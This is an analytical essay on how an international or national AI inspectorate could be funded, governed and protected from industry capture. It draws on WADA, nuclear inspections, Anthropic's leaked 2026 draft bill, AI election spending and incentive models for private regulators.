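### Unpaid dues at the World Anti-Doping Agency

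Governments and the Olympic movement jointly fund the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private foundation, and governments support its rules through a UNESCO convention. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned substance. WADA accepted China's explanation that their food had been contaminated, and an independent investigation later cleared WADA's handling of the case.

The United States has withheld its dues to WADA under both President Biden and President Trump. In February 2026 a new law made payment conditional on an outside audit, and WADA refused the audit (WTOP News' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026). WADA said that accountants already audited its finances and that governments had agreed from the start not to attach conditions to their dues. It said the result would be "chaos" if every government attached them (Hindustan Times' *WADA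 shrugs off USA withholding dues*).

The American dues of $3.7 million a year are less than 7% of WADA's budget, and extra money from other governments covered much of the gap. In February WADA's president called the agency financially very stable. By November the unpaid American dues had reached $11.4 million, and WADA's risk committee ranked the agency's finances as its biggest risk (Carveth, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, 2026). Russia hadn't paid either, and the shortfall was leaving less money for research (Mile. A Minute., *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million*, 2026).

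The United States also lost its seat on WADA's executive committee because it withheld dues. An audit isn't an unreasonable request, and both Democrats and Republicans supported it. But if WADA gave in, other governments would learn that they could also withhold money when they disliked a decision.

Weapons inspectors are exposed to the same pressure. Stricker (2026) wrote in October, in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, that two leading non-proliferation agencies faced limits on American funding, even though the State Department had said the agencies directly advanced American security.

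### What kept these bodies useful

Nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. An inspector can weigh a container and measure its radiation, and a state that disputes the result can have the measurement repeated. It is much harder to determine whether a government intends to build a bomb.

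Accurate measurements are of little use to inspectors who lack access. In the 1980s, the IAEA correctly measured the uranium Iraq declared but missed its weapons programme. In 2003, with much wider access, it rightly found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme.

Inspectors can check a country's declarations against intelligence from member states. In 1993 American satellite images helped the IAEA challenge North Korea's account of its plutonium. Inspectors can also correct the intelligence, as they did with the forged Niger documents. But working with intelligence agencies can discredit inspectors. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that American spies had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the Security Council replaced their organisation that December.

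### What an AI inspectorate would inspect

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That August, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different model, an international body that would certify countries' regulators instead of inspecting companies. Members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification.

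The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

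Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. They are expensive physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors could count them and track them to a data centre. However, an operator can quickly switch a chip from running an approved chatbot to helping train a banned model, whereas reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb.

Data centres are more like enrichment plants. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably detect a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips by its size and power use, but that groups of fewer than 100 chips would be quite difficult to find. To check a training run, inspectors would also have to see its code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

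Finished models are the least like nuclear material. A model is a file that people can copy, so an inspector who finds one copy can't tell how many others exist. Tests of whether a model is dangerous are also much less reliable than weighing uranium.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If that trend continued for three years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly by interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers, so they would have to make judgements about people that nuclear inspectors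 can mostly avoid.

### Who would control the inspectors

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the draft treaty's executive council. The council could take new action only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that would carry out inspections. Monitored training runs would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

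The council could recall the director-general, and the article that gives it this power doesn't require misconduct or a hearing. Both countries would have to agree to dismiss the director, but either one could block the appointment of a successor. A rule like the one the tribunal applied to Bustani would protect a director whom both governments wanted to remove.

Funding would be a bigger problem than at WADA. Only the two council members would pay for the regular budget, so if they split it equally, either could halve it by not paying.

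The council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places where a member suspects cheating. Under the consensus rule alone, either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. But no state has ever requested one under that treaty, so the rule is untested.

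Scher and colleagues defend the vetoes by arguing that no agreement can work without both powers. Each would also keep gathering its own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the inspectorate completely. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991. Those inspections are a better precedent for inspecting superpowers than the IAEA, whose strictest rules apply to states without nuclear weapons.

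The draft would concentrate chips in declared facilities, partly because such facilities are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. After what happened in Iran, a government might see the declaration as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might expose secrets, and lacks the political support it needs.

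### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed on much less than this. In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). At their September summit they also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

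In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Sharing methods would be useful, but it wouldn't give either country the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

Even the warning channel depends on developers to report incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

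### Why allies might distrust an American body

The United States could instead set up its own body and invite other countries to accept its results. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to treat an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. Hassabis's proposed Standards Body would probably face this objection. If American developers paid for the tests and helped design them, a foreign rival that failed would suspect the tests favoured its competitors.

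Secrecy would make this worse. The same specialists warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become a major target for spies, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets. Washington might then ask allies to accept a certificate without showing them the evidence. Allies gained another reason for caution in June, when the EU suddenly lost access to Mythos 5.

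A council of two superpowers wouldn't solve this problem for everyone else. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), which would give more countries a say but could also slow decisions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, since it recognises only five states as nuclear powers, yet nearly every country has joined it. But the IAEA's board has 35 members from every region, and governments, not reactor builders, pay for most of its inspections.

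## Whether these patterns carry over to frontier AI

No international AI inspectorate exists, and the national bodies that examine frontier models are too new to have a record like the FAA's. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Researchers have mostly studied how AI companies try to influence the rules that these bodies will later enforce.

### Evidence of influence on AI policy

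Wei and colleagues listed 15 ways an industry can influence policy, from campaign donations to swamping officials with information. They asked 17 experts which ones AI companies were using in the United States. Fifteen experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control over what information officials get.

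These counts depend on what experts can see. Companies' speeches are public, but outsiders rarely learn of private threats. Wei and colleagues also left threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States. In addition, an expert can say that companies use a method without claiming that it changed policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture drawn from earlier research and press reports. They looked for these patterns in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases. The most common were "narrative capture", mainly claims that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which includes contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

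Many of these cases could be ordinary political argument. An executive who says that a rule would slow innovation may be right, and legislators may ignore the argument anyway. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, each case would need evidence that policy changed at the public's expense. Few reporters cover how officials apply a rule, so news articles also tend to miss industry influence at that stage.

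Companies don't seem to bury American officials in technical material, in the way Wagner described, when they submit written comments on AI rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, trade associations, civil society groups, government bodies and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

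Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. But trade associations often speak for businesses and cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may rely on them to make the arguments that cite sources. A company can also describe its own experience without citing anything. And comments may matter less than private meetings. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

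In Europe, the best-documented lobbying concerned the code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with nearly 1,000 participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, reported that developers had attended separate workshops with the drafters. Other participants had much less access, and in some meetings could do little more than vote online on which questions should be answered. The Commission had said from the start that it would hold these workshops, because developers would have to follow the code.

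Executives at Google and Meta publicly criticised the code in February 2025. The next draft, in March, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list. Nobody has shown that the criticism caused this change. The developers also didn't get everything they wanted, since the final code still calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

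The closest thing to evidence about enforcement is a case involving AI chips. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. The timing of the handover is suspicious, but Commerce may have given up the case because the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Commerce would also decide whether to block a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act.

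This research shows companies trying to influence policy and sometimes getting better access than others, but none of it shows that an industry has captured a working AI regulator.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the main terms:

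- Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
- The government could block a model only if serious harm was foreseeable and imminent, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
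- Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.
- Federal law would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

Supporters of strict rules objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit rating agencies may have done something similar when competition increased.

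The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

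The override of state laws in Anthropic's draft bill was awkward for the company, which had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

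Anthropic had some reason to worry, since the government had suspended its newest models for 18 days in June. Bullock thought that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers and rulemaking if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. He also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and found that it improved on the FRONTIER Act, for example by giving auditors better access to information.

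Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a reply quoted by thezvi. He said that the harm threshold came directly from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. But he also said the draft would leave in place the export controls that officials used in June, so by his account it might not prevent a similar suspension.

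The fear of political abuse explains the court's role better than it explains why evaluators are unlicensed. A hostile administration could refuse licences to evaluators it disliked, but a licensing scheme could let them appeal. The high threshold is also hard to justify by pointing to California's use of the same figure, because a figure can serve different purposes in different laws. Mowshowitz observed that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold, although most people would want a developer to report such an attack.

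Cimino promised to make clear that states would keep an important role, and said Anthropic was considering ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wanted government agencies or licensed third parties to test models, and states to be free to adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum. Within six weeks Anthropic had moved towards its critics' position on two of their main complaints.

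Amodei also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Safety experts and progressive lawmakers still thought the proposal too weak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and Rep. Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

The episode isn't a case of capture, since Congress didn't adopt the draft. If Congress had adopted it instead of the FRONTIER Act, critics could have argued persuasively that this was corrosive capture. Their argument would be weaker if the alternative was no federal law. The draft looks less like an attempt to burden small competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million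 or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

### Frontier AI and four older industries

Dickinson argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. He thinks all three conditions apply to AI but offers no data. The table compares frontier AI with four industries that have a longer record. The last column gives the probable effect on the risk that industry captures an AI regulator, followed by the strength of the evidence.

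| Factor | Frontier AI | Aviation | Drugs | Nuclear power | Finance | Effect on risk in AI (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Fewer than ten | Two dominate large airliners | Hundreds | Dozens of operators | Thousands, with a few giants | Raises it (moderate) |
| Knowledge gap | Very wide, with no settled tests | Wide for new designs | Narrower, because regulators see trial data | Moderate | Wide for complex products | Raises it (fairly strong) |
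| Speed of change | Months | Decades | About ten years per drug | Decades | Months to years | Raises it (weak) |
| Money at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Billions per aircraft model | Billions per successful drug | Billions per plant | Trillions in assets | Raises it (moderate) |
| Public attention | High in late 2026 | High after crashes | Steady among patients | High after accidents | High after crises | Lowers it while it lasts (moderate) |
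| Visibility of failure | Often hard to trace | Immediate | Delayed but often traceable | Rare and obvious | Often hidden until a crisis | Raises it (moderate) |
| Secrecy | Trade and national security secrets | Trade secrets, but public crash reports | Trade secrets, but many public trial results | Some security secrets | Confidential bank inspections | Raises it (weak) |
| Organised opposition | Well funded, partly by a developer | Pilots' unions and victims' families | Patients, doctors and lawyers | Anti-nuclear groups | Consumer groups with less money | Lowers it (weak so far) |

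The knowledge gap between regulators and companies has the best evidence, because the FAA missed the danger in the 737 MAX partly by relying on what Boeing told it. Drug regulators have found ways to narrow the gap. American law requires companies to register most clinical trials publicly, so FDA reviewers know which results a company should have and can ask for any that are missing. They also often reanalyse the raw data. Frontier developers keep no comparable public register of their tests.

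A small number of firms can organise easily, as Olson's theory predicts, and an auditor with three clients can't afford to lose one. But a regulator can watch eight developers more closely than 800. The number of firms also doesn't seem decisive, since regulators had similar problems in aviation, where two manufacturers dominate large airliners, and in Japanese nuclear power, where there were about ten big utilities.

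*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators of AI, argues that the reward for releasing a model first could exceed anything a government offers a regulator for honesty. Suppose a month's head start is worth $600 million to a developer, and each dollar of benefit to the regulator costs the developer $1.25. By Laffont and Tirole's formula, the government would have to offer the regulator $480 million to make silence unprofitable. No legislature would pay that, but a company couldn't secretly give an official that much either. A well-paid job is a more realistic favour, so this calculation probably exaggerates the temptation.

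*Both eyes open* also suggests that having many private regulators would make capture less likely, although the paper didn't model capture. Research on credit ratings has had mixed findings, which is a reason to doubt this unless somebody checks the private regulators' work.

The speed of AI development could both weaken and strengthen oversight. When a new model comes out every few months, examiners have little time to develop their own tests and may use the developer's. But they also make decisions often enough to learn from mistakes, whereas a nuclear regulator may wait decades for evidence that its reviews are too lenient. Examiners can learn this way only if people can trace harm to a model; otherwise, a lenient examiner may keep a good reputation.

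Of these patterns, the link between secrecy and capture has the weakest support. Patent examiners did favours in decisions that few outsiders checked, but SEC lawyers acted no differently in cases that attracted heavy media attention. National security may also prevent an examiner of frontier AI from publishing the most important findings, even if the developer agrees, which is rarely a problem with aircraft makers.

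These factors also affect one another, so we can't conclude that AI is riskier just because five or six of them raise the risk. For example, fast change matters mostly because it widens the knowledge gap.

Ball suggests that groups whose income AI threatens could press a central regulator to restrict models that compete with them. These groups include teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many other white-collar workers. The older comparisons partly miss this possibility. A bar association might ask the regulator to ban legal advice from chatbots on the grounds that bad advice is dangerous, much as railways wanted limits on trucks. Ball has no data either, but many professions already have strong lobbies, so a regulator could end up protecting them rather than AI developers.

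### Quiet politics and loud politics

The best-known argument that business can lose is in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. He studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians deferred to business leaders, who knew the subject and often sat on the committees that drafted the reforms. Managers usually got what they wanted. But voters understood executive pay and were angry about it, so politicians had a reason to resist managers, and managers' expertise counted for less.

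AI has become a prominent political issue. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). In the same election, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Anthropic's draft bill fits Culpepper's argument quite well, because the company circulated it quietly and, within days of the leak, promised changes.

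However, voters can care about a subject without following every decision about it. Many are angry about data centres, but few will read a regulation on how often a developer must change its auditor. If Congress passes a strict law, much of the important work will move to technical committees, where Culpepper would expect companies to have an advantage again. His cases, though, come from corporate governance in rich democracies, where a bad rule might cost shareholders money but wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The prospect of mass casualties might keep people's attention on AI longer.

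### Rival developers and dissenting employees

Rivals can expose each other's false claims. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that even a poorly informed official can sometimes reach the right decision by listening to parties with opposed interests, since one will want to reveal the facts that the other hides. If a developer tells Congress that a safety test is impossible, a competitor may already have run that test and could say so.

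Developers disagree publicly about how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, which gets some of its money from Anthropic, wants stricter ones. But developers can rarely examine each other's unreleased models, which limits what they can expose about a rival. They also share some interests. Leading the Future wants a single national law that overrides state laws, and Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of the same laws.

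Employees know things about a developer that its rivals don't, and the developer can't easily replace its best researchers. After Leading the Future helped defeat the author of New York's AI law in a primary, OpenAI staff protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, NDTV Profit reports. He had given the network $25 million earlier in the year, so the protest halved what he would have given.

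Staff don't always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's success. In June 2024, by contrast, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. These examples show that employees can change what a company does, but not that they usually push it towards stricter oversight.

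### What AI money bought in November 2026

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 it backed won. NDTV Profit notes that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with a 40% chance would expect about 41 winners even if its money had no effect.

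Contested races are more informative. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores lost the race, the most prominent fight over AI, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Other counts put the figure at about $4.1 million. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

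White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. About $75 million went to losing campaigns in those races, but cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of that in Ohio alone, so the total is weak evidence about AI spending. Democrats also won large majorities in both chambers, and many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

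Some of the money went to people who already agreed with the donors. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written major state AI laws before they ran for Congress. Nothing suggests that the money changed their views, but it does make part of the organised support for strict rules depend on a developer and its chief executive. If Anthropic later wanted a rule that hurt its competitors, it might get a friendlier hearing than those competitors would.

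Leading the Future was less successful at winning loyalty. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI regulation that its funders opposed. Before the election, Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a report that thezvi quotes.

Donations may buy meetings with legislators more reliably than they buy legislators' votes. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with members of Congress. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that they would be meeting donors. Such access is most useful on the technical questions that voters ignore.

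Leading the Future also has an easier task than its opponents, because it mostly wants to block legislation. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Democrats will hold 56 seats. Even if every Democrat supports a strict AI law, it will need at least four Republican votes, and the president could still veto it.

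## Designs meant to resist capture and political attack

If Congress does pass a strict AI law, the law's design will affect how easily developers or politicians can weaken it later. Each of the many remedies tried in other industries blocks some routes to capture but leaves others open, and a few also make the regulator easier to attack politically.

### Adding a third player

Regulators and firms deal with each other for years, so theorists often treat enforcement as a repeated game. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz based his repeated game on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both would be better off if neither did.

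Suppose a regulator can be flexible or strict, and a firm can comply or evade. If both cooperate, with the regulator flexible and the firm compliant, each gets 3 points. If neither cooperates, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single encounter, neither side would cooperate. But the regulator can start out flexible and then copy the firm's last move. A firm that evades once and then complies gets 5 followed by 0, which is less than the 6 it would have earned by complying twice. So even a selfish firm has a reason to comply if it expects to meet the regulator again.

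Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, argued that the conditions that encourage cooperation between inspectors and firms often encourage capture and corruption too. An inspector who knows a firm well can forgive an honest mistake, but she can also overlook deliberate wrongdoing in return for a favour. Governments can reduce this risk by limiting inspectors' discretion, rotating them, or having one agency oversee several industries, but these measures all make it harder for inspectors and firms to build trust. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a broad agency of this kind, which would handle competition and data protection as well as AI safety testing.

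Tripartism instead adds a public-interest group alongside the regulator and the firm. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations, and can sue the firm under the same law. On his website, Braithwaite argues that without some third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

The group can stop harmful deals by making them unprofitable. Suppose a firm can save $10 million by not repairing a fault that would cost the public $30 million. An official will overlook the fault for favours that cost the firm $3 million, so the firm gains $7 million. Now let p be the chance that the group finds out and wins a lawsuit, which forces the firm to make the repair and pay a $10 million fine. The firm's expected gain is

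10(1 − p) − 10p − 3 = 7 − 20p.

If p is above 35%, the firm does better by making the repair.

The same power can block useful cooperation. Suppose the law requires a $10 million repair, but a $4 million repair would leave the public only $1 million worse off. A sensible regulator would accept the cheaper repair, but a group that insists on full compliance could sue. Letting the group negotiate reduces this problem, because the firm could offer $2 million of extra monitoring and still save $4 million. But a group that attracts donations by fighting the industry may still prefer to sue.

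Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some capture is desirable. They use the word more broadly than usual, to include a regulator who bends a rule to everyone's benefit.

The group's leaders might also sell out to the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the role contestable, so that a rival could expose and replace a group that had become too friendly with it. But somebody has to choose between the rivals, and a politician who does so can use the choice for patronage. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take seriously enough the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

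Some of the best evidence for a third player comes from utility prices. In Florida, a public counsel appointed by the legislature represents customers in reviews of electricity and telephone prices. In 2009 the economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by the counsel accounted for most of the price cuts customers received over about 25 years. The companies often got more freedom in their accounting in return, so the counsel didn't stop useful deals. But it's much easier to tell whether a price cut is good for customers than whether an AI model is safe enough.

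A group with full access to a frontier model would hold trade secrets and perhaps national security secrets. Many of the groups with enough expertise also share funders or former colleagues with developers.

The FRONTIER Act would give a similar role to state attorneys general. Those who opt in would receive examiners' reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The Tobin Project lists involving state and local officials as one way to prevent capture of federal agencies. Attorneys general come from both parties, so some will usually have little reason to protect the president's friends. However, the federal attorney general could pause a state's case by suing over the same violations. The state could resume its case only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a friendly federal settlement might protect a developer from every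 state.

### Letting private regulators compete

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Clark and Hadfield hoped competition would push regulators to invent better tests than a government department could.

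Companies might instead choose the most lenient regulator. Ball, whose voluntary scheme is similar, expects private bodies to compete partly on cost, and a careless examination is usually cheaper than a careful one. The government therefore has to make careful examinations more profitable.

*Both eyes open* compares two ways to do this. In its model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. The AI companies see its decision and then choose to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only if their regulator is careful. Unsafe companies develop their products faster, but they risk a disaster, and a regulator that catches them will slow them down.

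The government can't directly see which regulators are careful. It can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from those that miss unsafe behaviour. *Both eyes open* calls the second scheme a "vigilant" incentive.

In the main example, being careful costs a regulator 1, and the government's payment is 1.2. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. The table shows what a regulator earns.

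| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. When a regulator invests in good tests, these companies behave safely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty, and loses the cost of the tests. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator still wouldn't collect it. Under the vigilant scheme, a careful regulator keeps its payment when companies are safe, and a careless one loses it.

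More generally, let g be the government's payment, c the extra cost of being careful, and p the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. With companies like those in the bottom row, being careful pays if

g(1 − p²) > c.

The chance is squared because two companies race each other in the model, and the regulator has to catch both to keep its payment. Any payment above 1 is enough if p is zero, but it must be above 1.33 if p is 50%.

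The paper then simulates 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whichever of their peers do best. Under bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies acted as if there were no regulation. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators were careful in cases where society wanted more safety than companies would choose. The table's top row partly explains why some were careless. Once every company is safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so more regulators become careless until some companies become unsafe again.

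In the simulation in *Both eyes open*, a government that regulated companies directly prevented more unsafe behaviour than the market did, but it also punished risks that society would have wanted companies to take. But the paper assumes that the government regulator is always careful and never captured or short of money, so the result is little evidence of which design resists capture better.

The vigilant scheme also depends on the government finding out what private regulators missed, which is certain in the model. Suppose the government finds out only a share q of the time. With companies like those in the bottom row, a careless regulator expects to keep 1.2(1 − q), while a careful one still earns 0.2. Being careful is therefore more profitable only if q is above 83%. If the government raised the payment to 3, q would need to be only a little above 33%, but the scheme would cost two and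 a half times as much.

Under the FRONTIER Act, examiners could lose their licence. The Act resembles the vigilant scheme, except that developers pay. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because it leaves technical methods to competing specialists instead of fixing them in law. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an examiner's findings. A second assessment would make a missed fault more likely to be found, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to order one.

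### What bank supervisors show about overlap

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the law makes the two take turns examining them. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used these turns to compare the supervisors. A bank couldn't choose whose turn it was, so differences between its state and federal ratings mostly reflected the supervisors rather than the bank.

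An overseer can be too lenient without being captured. One study found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that state supervisors reversed some of these downgrades. Where state supervisors were more lenient, banks failed more often and repaid less government aid. The study found no sign that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

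If two overseers who apply the same rules differ this much, a firm that can choose between them has an obvious reason to choose the more lenient one. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its federal supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier to deal with. The office relied on fees from the firms it supervised, and at least 12% of its revenue came from Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

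When supervisors take turns examining a firm, the firm can't choose the more lenient one, and the stricter supervisor's ratings reveal the other's leniency. Examiners of AI developers could also take turns.

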